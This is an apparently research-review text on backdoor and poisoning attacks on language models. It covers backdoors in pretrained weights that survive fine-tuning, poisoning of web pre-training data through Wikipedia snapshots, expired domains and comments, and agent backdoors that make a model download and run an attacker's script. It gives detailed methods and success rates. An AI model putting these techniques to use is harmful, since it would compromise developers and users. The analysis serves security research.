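The most widely reported demonstration of 2026 is by Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, drawing on a report in The Register, she first fine-tuned an open model to change its JavaScript conventions even when told not to. She then needed only ten poisoned examples to make it "reliably" write code that would let an attacker run commands on another machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

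Ten examples is far below the thresholds of Souly and colleagues, whose formula predicts a success rate of 7% to 19%. The two results may not conflict, because Digital Trends names no model or trigger and gives no success rate or number of epochs. Ten examples could have a large effect if they were repeated many times in a small dataset. The model might also have written the unsafe code without any trigger, which would be easier to teach and easier to notice. The French article *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* says that such hidden behaviours appear only under specific conditions, but it is describing the technique in general rather than this test. The test is therefore poor evidence that ten examples are enough for a keyword backdoor, though it is good evidence that one person can cheaply make a model write dangerous code.

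The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A victim would see a slanted answer or a common programming mistake, and might never connect it with the training data. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that the industry lacks tools to detect tampering reliably even when the weights are public. But attackers may prefer easier methods, such as the malicious code that JFrog counted, which requires no training.

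In *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, flyingpenguin argues that a poisoned copy of a model doesn't affect people who use only the developer's official release, and that digital signatures can confirm that they have it. This is a good answer to altered copies like PoisonGPT, but it doesn't help a company that downloads the genuine model and then fine-tunes it on poisoned data.

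## Backdoors hidden in pre-trained weights before the user fine-tunes

An attacker who publishes poisoned weights needs a backdoor that survives the user's fine-tuning on clean data. Kurita and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the user's task but not the learning rate or optimiser. In the setting they call full data knowledge, the attacker also has the user's dataset, which is possible when the dataset is public. Otherwise the attacker has to use a proxy dataset for a similar task from another source. For example, the attacker might poison BERT with long film reviews from IMDb before the user fine-tunes it on SST-2, a standard set of single sentences from film reviews.

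Clean fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor even if the keyword never appears in the user's data. Suppose the user downloads the toy classifier with a keyword weight of 8, which raises a negative review's logit from −4 to +4. Fine-tuning on clean reviews doesn't change this weight. But if it makes the classifier more confident, so that the review's logit without the keyword falls to −9, adding the keyword raises the logit only to −1, or a 27% probability of "positive". In a real model, fine-tuning also changes the layers that process the keyword's vector.

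### The effect of one clean training step

Kurita and colleagues write the attacker's goal as:

θ_P = arg min over θ of L_P( FT(θ) )

Here θ stands for weights the attacker could publish, and FT(θ) for those weights after the user fine-tunes them. The poisoning loss L_P is low when the model gives triggered inputs the attacker's label. The fine-tuned model must also keep its accuracy on clean inputs. Choosing θ is a two-level problem because the attacker would have to carry out the user's whole fine-tuning run to score a single θ.

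Plain poisoning avoids the difficulty by minimising L_P(θ) and ignoring the user's training. Kurita and colleagues instead estimate what the first step of that training will do. The user subtracts η∇L_FT from the weights, where η is the learning rate and ∇L_FT is the gradient of the user's loss. To a first approximation, this changes the poisoning loss by:

change in L_P ≈ −η · (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The expression in brackets is the inner product of the two gradients, found by multiplying them weight by weight and adding the results. It is negative when a step that lowers the user's loss raises the attacker's.

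In a model with only two weights, if ∇L_P is (3, −1) and ∇L_FT is (−1, 2), their inner product is −3 − 2 = −5. With η = 0.01, one clean step raises the poisoning loss by 0.05. If the model gave the attacker's label a probability of 98%, a loss of 0.02, the step raises the loss to 0.07 and lowers the probability to about 93%. A hundred steps like this would destroy the backdoor, although in practice the gradients change as the weights change.

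Kurita and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the attacker's loss:

L_P(θ) + λ · max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the paper's usual value, an inner product of −5 adds 0.5 to the loss, while a positive one adds nothing. The attacker's training therefore favours weights from which a fine-tuning step on clean data does not raise the poisoning loss. An attacker who lacks the user's data computes ∇L_FT on the proxy dataset.

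The penalty accounts for only one step of the user's fine-tuning, so it can't guarantee that the backdoor survives the whole run. Training for three epochs on the 67,349 sentences in the common version of SST-2, in batches of 32, takes about 6,300 steps.

The second part of the method changes the keyword's vector before the training with the penalty. Kurita and colleagues replaced it with the average vector of ten words that indicate the target label, such as "great" and "excellent". The model then processes the meaningless keyword much like a strongly positive word. The user's training should preserve the response to such words, because sentiment classification depends on it. The method also relies on the keyword being so rare that the user's training hardly changes its vector.

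### What survived in BERT

Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned BERT models on clean SST-2 data, first with a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 32, then with a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 8. The table gives the attack success rates after fine-tuning. A clean BERT mislabelled 4.2% of the triggered sentences with the first settings and 6.3% with the second.

| Attacker's data | Plain, lower rate | Penalty, lower rate | Penalty and new vector, lower rate | Plain, higher rate | Penalty, higher rate | Penalty and new vector, higher rate |
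|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (user's own data) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 39.5% | 50.5% | 63.1% |
| IMDb | 14.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 10.3% | 29.6% | 52.8% |
| Yelp | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25.5% | 14.3% | 50.0% |
| Amazon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14.7% | 10.3% | 55.8% |

The penalty seems to have made the backdoor's survival more reliable without being necessary for it. The contrast between 14.5% and 99.8% comes from one of three proxy datasets, IMDb. With the other two, plain poisoning survived the lower learning rate completely. The IMDb run had also damaged the model, whose clean accuracy was 83.1%, about ten points below a clean BERT's. When Kurita and colleagues repeated the test on XLNet, another pre-trained model, plain poisoning kept a success rate of 94.9% with IMDb but fell to 50.5% with Yelp.

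At the higher rate, the penalty alone did worse than plain poisoning with the Yelp and Amazon data. Much of the remaining success depended on the new vector. Plain poisoning with the new vector reached 57.2% with Amazon data, slightly more than the full method, but only 29.0% with IMDb data, so the penalty did help there.

The higher learning rate caused nearly all of the drop in the attack's success. When Kurita and colleagues changed one setting at a time, the higher rate cut the full method's success to 65.0%, while the smaller batches left it at 99.7%. The first-order formula doesn't predict this difference, because batches of 8 mean four times as many steps. The formula omits terms that grow with the square of the learning rate, which may be part of the reason.

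A user could therefore raise the learning rate as a defence, but this can also make a clean model less accurate. Under the second settings, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 90.9% for a clean BERT and from 93.9% to 85.4% for a clean XLNet.

Results varied more on other tasks. On a dataset of offensive comments, the full method succeeded 96.7% to 100% of the time at the lower learning rate. Spam filters were much harder to attack, even though the researchers inserted 30 keywords into each email. With the user's own data, the full method made the filter pass 57.8% of spam, while the penalty alone made it pass 0.4%, no more than a clean model. Plain poisoning made it pass 97.1%, but did so by ruining the filter. Its macro F1 on clean emails, which weights both classes equally, was 41.0 instead of 99.0.

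Kurita and colleagues suspect spam resists the attack because spam emails contain so many strong signals, such as repeated get-rich-quick offers. In the toy classifier, an email with a score of −12 would still be classified as spam even if the keyword had a weight of 8.

Company names also worked as keywords. Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, and the resulting classifier labelled every negative test sentence containing one of them as positive. Its accuracy on clean sentences was 92%. But they had access to the full fine-tuning dataset, and film reviews seldom mention these companies. A classifier of business news would see the names often during clean fine-tuning, with both labels, which should weaken the backdoor.

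### Poisoning the early layers

In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) attribute the fading of backdoors during fine-tuning to their position in the network. Plain poisoning computes its loss from the last layer's output, so it mainly changes the upper layers, which are also the layers that fine-tuning changes most. Li and colleagues therefore applied the classifier to every layer's output and summed the losses, which forced even the first layers to respond to the keyword.

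They tested the method at a learning rate of 0.0001, five times Kurita and colleagues' usual rate, with one keyword in each text. These are the success rates after clean fine-tuning:

| User's data | Attacker's data | Clean model | Plain poisoning | Penalty | All layers poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 8.9% | 12.0% | 18.0% | 56.5% |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 8.9% | 14.4% | 16.0% | 51.0% |
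| IMDb | IMDb | 8.6% | 17.7% | 24.5% | 44.0% |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 8.6% | 11.0% | 11.5% | 15.0% |

At this learning rate, the older methods did little better than no attack. However, Li and colleagues compared their method with the penalty alone, not with the penalty and the new vector together. In the first row, their backdoor lowered clean accuracy by three points and still failed on more than 40% of triggered sentences.

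The method did worst on long texts. The average SST-2 sentence has about 10 words and the average IMDb review about 230. Inserting ten keywords instead of one raised the 15.0% in the last row to 55.7%, but a film review with ten meaningless tokens would look odd to readers.

To check their explanation, Li and colleagues read off a prediction from each layer after the user's fine-tuning. The lower layers still responded strongly to the keyword, and the effect faded only in the top few. But in a model poisoned with the penalty method, the lower layers responded to the keyword almost as they would to any other unfamiliar token. These results support their explanation for BERT. Changes to early layers can still disable a backdoor, though. Khilar disabled half of his backdoors by applying the changes from a clean fine-tune to the early layers.

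Li and colleagues also used pairs of tokens as triggers. Like Yang and colleagues, they added correctly labelled texts containing only one token of the pair, so that neither token worked alone. They wanted to defeat searches for single keywords, such as the vocabulary scan that Kurita and colleagues had proposed. BERT has about 30,000 tokens, so a scan of every pair would have to test some 450 million combinations.

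On SST-2, the pair of trigger tokens succeeded 54.5% of the time, about as often as one token. On the Enron emails, the pair succeeded 72.4% of the time, compared with 48.4% for one token. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning doesn't easily erase a learned connection between two tokens. A simpler possibility is that a pair puts twice as many trigger tokens into a long email.

### Keywords without a known task

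The attackers in Kurita's and Li's studies know what the user's task will be. Three studies from 2021 describe attacks that don't need this knowledge. In two of them, the attack exploits how people build a classifier from BERT. BERT adds a special token to the start of every text, and the user attaches a new output layer, or head, that reads only this token's final vector. If a keyword always produces the same vector, the head gives every text containing the keyword the same label, whatever the task.

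The attacker chooses the vector, but the user's training decides which label it gets. Suppose a head computes the logit for "positive" as h·v + b from a vector v with two numbers. The attacker has tied keyword A to the vector (1, 1) and keyword B to its opposite, (−1, −1). Two users might end up with these heads:

| User's head | Keyword A | Keyword B |
|---|---|---|
| h = (2, −0.5), b = 0.1 | Logit +1.6, 83% positive | Logit −1.4, 20% positive |
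| h = (−1.5, 0.3), b = 0.1 | Logit −1.1, 25% positive | Logit +1.3, 79% positive |

The attacker can't predict which keyword will make the fine-tuned classifier output "positive", but if the keywords are tied to opposite vectors, there is a good chance that each label has a keyword that triggers it. Anyone who can query the classifier can try each keyword and see which label it triggers.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) present a version of this attack, NeuBA, in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*. They continued BERT's pre-training with an extra loss that tied each of six rare symbols to its own vector. They then fine-tuned the model on clean data for sentiment, offensive language and spam, using five random seeds. For each label, they reported the success rate of the most successful symbol, which averaged 91.9% to 100%. Clean accuracy on SST-2 was 93.2%, compared with 93.6% for an unpoisoned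 BERT. The label a symbol triggered changed with the fine-tuning seed, so an attacker who could not query the classifier would have to guess it.

In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) tested the NeuBA model that its makers had put on Hugging Face. One of its six trigger symbols succeeded 98.7% of the time, but the average over all six was 31.0%, so reporting only the best symbol hides how often the others failed. With the same symbols, their own method averaged 78.3%.

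Shen, Ji and colleagues also tie keywords to fixed vectors. During the poisoning, they train the model to keep all other outputs close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. They spread the vectors evenly over the space of outputs to reach as many labels as possible. Eight keywords covered an average of 95% of the labels in a news dataset with four topics, but only 67.8% in a dataset with nine classes. Sixteen keywords raised coverage of the nine classes to 82%.

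They measured strength by how many copies of a keyword it took, on average, to change a label. The table compares their weights with weights they poisoned for SST-2 with Kurita and colleagues' full method.

| User's clean dataset | Weights poisoned for SST-2 | Weights poisoned for no particular task |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 2.35 | 1.30 |
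| IMDb (film reviews) | 4.03 | 1.53 |
| Twitter (abusive comments) | 6.27 | 1.14 |
| Enron (spam) | 9.30 | 5.02 |

A backdoor made for one task thus had some effect on others but needed many more copies. Spam remained the hardest task for both methods.

The two methods also stored the link between keyword and output differently. Shen, Ji and colleagues swapped the token vectors of their backdoored model with those of a clean BERT. The keywords still produced the preset output in the backdoored model and had no effect in the clean one. The link was in the layers, so replacing suspicious token vectors would not have removed it.

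### What weakens these backdoors

Shen, Ji and colleagues usually fine-tuned on 8,000 examples, which favours the attacker. When they used more Amazon reviews, most keywords began to weaken at 128,000 reviews, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked. But when they trained on the same data for 25 epochs, most keywords weakened a little at first and then stayed about as strong. They note that most classification datasets on Hugging Face have fewer than 100,000 examples, so few users would remove the backdoor by accident.

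The NeuBA study found that the attack also succeeded much less often at higher learning rates and when the keywords occurred in the user's data. On Enron emails, such keywords succeeded less than 20% of the time on average. A result from Shen, Ji and colleagues seems to contradict this. Their keyword "the" occurred 40,124 times in the user's 8,000 reviews, but adding an average of 1.72 extra copies still changed the label. "Useful" occurred only 128 times and took an average of 3.46 copies.

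Their explanation is that the model responded to "the" only when a text contained enough copies of it, presumably because they had inserted every keyword five times per text during poisoning. The backdoor therefore survived as a response to an unusual number of copies, which clean reviews rarely contradict. Words that mattered for the user's task were much weaker triggers. It took 8.40 copies of "great" or 14.8 of "bad" to trigger the backdoor, probably because learning sentiment changes how the model processes these words.

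NeuBA has another weak point in a small layer between BERT's last main layer and the head. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues reset this layer to random values before fine-tuning, the attack's success rate on SST-2 fell from 100% to 58.0% for one label and from 93.0% to 7.2% for the other, with no loss of clean accuracy. They conclude that resetting layers can't resist the attack. That seems too pessimistic for sentiment and spam, but on offensive comments the attack still succeeded 75.9% of the time for one label.

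### Scrambling the representation

The third attack, *BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021), uses no preset vector. It corrupts BERT's original training task, which is to fill in hidden words. The researchers replaced the correct words with random ones in texts that contained a keyword, then continued pre-training. The model learned to produce a useless representation whenever the keyword appeared. The attacker can't choose which label the model gives, and aims only to make it wrong.

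Chen, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned this model on ten tasks. The keyword cut accuracy on SST-2 from 92.20% to 51.26%, about the level of guessing. The F1 score for recognising names of people and places fell from 87.95 to 40.94. The main score for question answering fell less, from 74.95 to 60.94. Without the keyword, performance on most tasks stayed within about 1% of a clean model's, but it fell from 65.70% to 60.65% on a small test of whether one sentence implies another, a drop that a careful user might notice.

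Even without a preset vector, the keyword may make the model give the same answer to every input. In a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, the triggered model had an accuracy of 31.62% and an F1 score of zero, so it never correctly recognised a matching pair. This would happen if it answered "different" every time.

Chen, Meng and colleagues also tried replacing the correct words with their opposites, but this backdoor did not carry over to the user's tasks at all. Accuracy on SST-2 inputs containing the trigger was 92.32%. They point out that opposites occur in the same contexts ("a good film", "a bad film"), so a model that predicts the opposite word still needs a normal representation of the text.

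### Newer language models

BERT has about 110 million parameters, and users give it a new output layer for each task. Chat models are much larger and keep their output layer. The gradient argument doesn't depend on either difference, and *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, two families of open models released in 2024. In its experiments, the user fine-tunes twice, first on clean examples of the task that the attacker poisoned and then on a different task.

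Cui and colleagues search for trigger tokens whose poisoning gradient has a high cosine similarity to the clean task's gradient. An ordinary trigger had a similarity of 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean SST-2 data. A trigger from the search had a similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%. Over several rounds of fine-tuning, the earlier methods they tested lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness, while their own method kept more than 99%. Because the search determines the trigger, the attacker can't freely choose a keyword such as a company's name.

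The ordinary trigger's result doesn't fit the first-order formula well. Its similarity of 0.20 is positive, so a clean step should have strengthened the backdoor slightly, but it weakened. Cui and colleagues compare gradients at the output of the last layer, not over all the weights, so the similarity they report may not describe the user's training steps. Two triggers are also too few to establish how similarity affects survival.

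Researchers disagree about how well BadEdit, which changes selected weights directly using only about 15 samples, survives later fine-tuning. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes BadEdit's backdoors as robust to it in models up to Llama-2-13B. Cui and colleagues compared their own method with earlier attacks, including BadEdit, and found that theirs had two to four times the success rate after fine-tuning. A backdoor that survives one short run on a small dataset may not survive several rounds, so claims of robustness are hard to interpret without the user's fine-tuning settings.

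In BERT, backdoors from simple data poisoning survived fine-tuning at the lower learning rate in three of Kurita and colleagues' four tests. The survey's claim that fine-tuning easily overwrites such backdoors is therefore too general, even for BERT.

A backdoor can also partly survive when the user's task is unrelated to the attacker's. *MetaBackdoor* reports a test of a model that had learned from programming data to reveal its system prompt when the input was long enough. After clean fine-tuning to sort news by topic, the model still did so about 40% of the time. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model without the backdoor. However, the trigger was input length, and a keyword backdoor might fade faster or more slowly.

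*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which agents' backdoors, learned from poisoned records of agents performing tasks, could also remain after further fine-tuning on trustworthy data. A later section discusses *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), which examines poisoned weights that the user fine-tunes with LoRA.

The BERT experiments are a fair guide to how clean fine-tuning affects backdoors in general. It often weakens a backdoor without removing it, and the result depends heavily on the learning rate and the amount of data. But the percentages from BERT don't apply to an 8-billion-parameter model, because a learning rate that is high for BERT may not be high for the larger model.

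The task-independent attacks carry over least to chat models. They work because the user trains a new head, which gives the keyword's vector a label, but a user who fine-tunes a chat model normally keeps the existing output layer. The attacker also has less need for a new head, because a chat model can already write an insult or a harmful answer before the user downloads it. The attacker can therefore tie the keyword directly to that behaviour without guessing the user's labels.

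## Backdoors planted in the pre-training text

An attacker who poisons pre-training text can only publish documents and hope that a developer collects them. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture, the rest of the data or the order in which the model will train on it. An attacker who publishes poisoned weights has trained the model and can test the backdoor first, but one who poisons the text can't test it until the developer releases the model.

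The chat format introduced after pre-training is another obstacle for the attacker. Post-training puts each conversation into a template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's messages from the model's replies. The attacker doesn't know which template the developer will use, and some models encode the markers as special tokens that ordinary web text can't produce. A poisoned web page therefore won't exactly match the conversations in which the backdoor is supposed to work.

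### How much of the text an outsider could alter

Most pre-training datasets include Wikipedia. Its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but dataset builders use snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, and a snapshot keeps any vandalism that was present when an article was copied. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that articles are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate to within about an hour when a given article would be copied and make a malicious edit just before then.

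A malicious Wikipedia edit must be made before the snapshot, but close enough to it that editors don't undo the edit first. About 32% of the reversions that Carlini and colleagues examined came more than an hour after the edit. Using cautious assumptions about timing, they estimated that a single attempt per article could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

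The researchers calculated these figures from past edits and did not change any articles. They expect bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below 6.5%, although repeated attempts on the same article would help the attacker. They told Wikimedia about the problem and suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. They estimate that editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

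The share of a training corpus that an attacker could poison through Wikipedia depends on how much of the corpus is Wikipedia. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) puts Wikipedia at 4.3% of the data for OLMo, an open language model, so an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that data. In Dolma 3, a newer corpus for the same family of models, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents, so poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect about 0.004% of them. The two shares are only roughly comparable, because the first measures the amount of data and the second the number of documents. The smaller share could still be several hundred thousand articles, since English Wikipedia has more than six million.

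Carlini and colleagues also studied datasets that are distributed as lists of links, so each user downloads the contents separately. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users receive. For $60 a year or less, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset the researchers examined. Most of these datasets were collections of captioned images. The researchers checked two of the image datasets for signs of such an attack and found none. Developers of language models mostly use stored copies of web pages instead, such as the public archive Common Crawl, and buying a domain doesn't alter copies already made.

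The latest estimate concerns public comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections. They replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages, then ran the copies through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3. For every 100,000 crawled pages, their rates give:

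| Stage | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Pages in the crawl | 100,000 |
| Page has a comment section | 3,400 |
| Comment survives conversion to plain text | 2,445 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 704 |
| Page passes the filters for English | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 134 |

About 0.13% of pages would reach the corpus with a poisoned comment. To place 250 poisoned pages in the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 187,000 pages, of which about 6,300 would have comment sections. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements because Common Crawl's stored copy of a page doesn't include their text.

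The estimate is probably too high for an actual attack. Graf and colleagues counted pages where they detected a comment section, but a site may require a login, hold comments for approval or block automated posts. Their poisoned comments also contained no trigger. They were fluent questions and answers of about 37 words that favoured one company over another. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. When the researchers tested this, rewriting removed strings meant to make a model produce gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

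### Four target behaviours

Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to test whether poison in pre-training text could affect the finished chatbot. They trained OLMo-style models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The poisoned documents imitated chats in the templates of five existing models, none of which matched the template used later. The researchers then gave the models clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

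| Target behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeat the prompt, including private text | Yes | Persisted |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect on safety |
| Favour one product or a false fact | No | Persisted |

The last of these isn't a backdoor, because it affects every user who asks about the subject. "Persisted" means only that the poisoned model differed measurably from a clean one. The comparison was stricter for the attack that made models repeat their prompts, where poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters revealed more of the prompt than clean models did when given a handwritten request designed to extract it.

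To identify gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p )

Here p is the probability the model gives to each of the N tokens. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Zhang, Rando and colleagues counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which means a typical token had a probability below 1%. Without the trigger, poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

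The attempt to remove refusals may have failed because the trigger had little to change during pre-training. As Souly and colleagues point out, a model that has only been pre-trained normally continues a harmful request with harmful text. In the toy classifier, the equivalent would be to insert the keyword into reviews that already have a 98% probability of being "positive", where the gradient on the keyword's weight is only −0.018. Later safety training teaches the model to refuse, and the model may have learned no exception for the trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest instead that their briefly trained models weren't capable enough to learn the behaviour. The trigger still had some effect, often making the models' answers incoherent.

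The researchers also repeated the gibberish attack with less poison. It still clearly worked when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, but not at 0.0001%. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so the researchers couldn't tell from these runs whether the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned tokens or their total number.

### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues separated the two by training larger models on more data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. For each of these eight combinations, they used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, with three random seeds for each number, making 72 models.

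Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers tested the models on 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger at the end. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuation by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training for every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

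The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. Their share of the training data falls steeply as the model grows:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of model size. This agrees with the earlier gibberish experiments when their percentages are converted to token counts. At 0.001%, Zhang, Rando and colleagues' models read about 1 million poisoned tokens, more than twice as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. At 0.0001%, they read about 100,000, fewer than in Souly and colleagues' 100 documents, which failed to plant the backdoor.

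The figure of 250 applies to one unusually simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which Souly and colleagues chose partly because they could measure it without post-training. They also ran experiments that took less compute, using the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia and a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on. When they resumed training from three different points in Pythia's original run, the backdoor became strong after about four batches made up entirely of poisoned text, or about 4,000 samples. Poisoned samples are less effective when packed this densely, perhaps because the model gets fewer updates from the same number of samples, so this count isn't directly comparable with 250.

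These models were also not finished chatbots. Souly and colleagues report that their pre-training backdoors did not persist through post-training, but they leave open what would happen with realistic post-training.

### An agent that runs the attacker's command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a more harmful behaviour through pre-training and post-training. The backdoored model writes a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change the script at any time without touching the model. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or roughly 500,000 short documents. Clean post-training (supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks) then turned the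 models into command-line agents, which answer a request by writing a command for the computer to run.

One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company, which could occur on that company's computers without the attacker's help. For the main results, Hu and colleagues tested each model 32 times on each of about 1,000 requests and counted a request as a success if at least one attempt produced the command. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded and the average success rate of a single attempt, both after all post-training.

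| Parameters | Paths: at least 1 of 32 | Paths: single attempt | Rare string: at least 1 of 32 | Rare string: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^32

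For the rare string, a uniform success rate of 1.8% would mean that 44% of requests set off the backdoor at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have been concentrated in that small group, where the backdoor worked about 17% of the time on average. For file paths, a uniform rate of 50.9% would make at least one success in 32 attempts practically certain, yet about 7% of requests never produced the command.

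Hu and colleagues justify the 32 attempts by noting that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. But those attempts all repeat the same request, while 32 users would make different ones. The chance that at least one of those users is attacked depends on the average single-attempt rate, and a rate of 1.8% makes it 44%. The 10.5% figure therefore understates the danger of a rare string that many users' agents read. If the attacker has only one chance at one machine, 1.8% is the better estimate.

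The comparison between the two triggers also isn't quite fair. The requests with file paths asked the agent to set something up, and downloading and running a script is a plausible way to do that. The requests with the rare string were for unrelated tasks, and the researchers had excluded any that involved downloading or installing. This difference may partly explain the path trigger's advantage.

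Models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command. Poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the researchers removed the rare string from the test requests, and never on ordinary terminal tasks. Neither test of the poisoned models included setup requests with another company's name in the path. Such requests would be the natural way to check whether similar triggers also work, since Hughes and colleagues' Biden backdoor also responded to other politicians. The path trigger did generalise to paths absent from the poisoned documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter models succeeded on 92.0% of requests with new paths and 92.2% of requests with paths from those documents.

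### Stating a rule or showing it

The results above come from documents, such as forum answers or notes about software changes, that state the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as if describing how a system works. Hu and colleagues also tried the older method of writing dialogues in which a user's message contains the trigger and an assistant replies with the command. They put these dialogues into 32 public chat templates, leaving out the one the finished agent would use.

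The dialogues barely worked. In the 4-billion-parameter models, they succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 3.2% of requests with file paths, compared with 92.7% for the prose statements. On requests with the rare string, the rates were 0.0% for the dialogues and 10.5% for the prose statements.

Hu and colleagues suggest that an agent learns a way of responding from dialogues, which clean post-training then replaces. They think it learns something more like a fact from prose statements, and that clean post-training trains it to use its knowledge without correcting this piece. Earlier research supports this explanation, having found that models fine-tuned on documents asserting a false fact could come to act on it. However, the statements were also more varied, with 50 writing styles compared with 20 for the dialogues. Dialogues can also be effective, since Zhang, Rando and colleagues used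 them for both of the backdoors that survived in their experiments.

The statements are harder to filter out of the data. A filter can look for chat markers in web text, but a document that describes a setup procedure looks like many harmless ones.

### Why the backdoor appears after supervised fine-tuning

The models rarely showed the backdoor behavior at the end of pre-training, but showed it much more often after supervised fine-tuning on clean data. The table gives the share of requests with at least one success in 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs.

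| Trigger and model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Paths, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Paths, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

The link between trigger and command came from pre-training, because the fine-tuning data contained neither. After pre-training alone, a model continues text and has not learned to answer a request in the agent's template with a terminal command. Its accuracy on ordinary terminal tasks was also about zero. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer requests with commands, and the poisoned link can then determine which command it writes. Preference training and reinforcement learning changed the success rate much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

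The backdoor is sometimes visible before fine-tuning. For file paths, the three models of the largest size averaged 30.2% but ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%, so at least one already produced the attacker's command for most requests. Hu and colleagues' explanation fits the general trend but doesn't account for such large differences between models trained in the same way. A developer who tests only the pre-trained model could still miss the backdoor, especially one with a rare string as its trigger.

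### Less poison and larger models

Backdoors that make a model produce a command needed far more poisoned documents than those that make it produce gibberish. When Hu and colleagues used 250 documents, the success rate was 0.0% in all five combinations of model size and trigger. With 2,500 documents and the rare string as the trigger, a 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once for 1.4% of requests. The rate was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 20.0% at the full poisoning rate of 0.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers attribute the lower rate at 50,000 documents than at 2,500 to chance.

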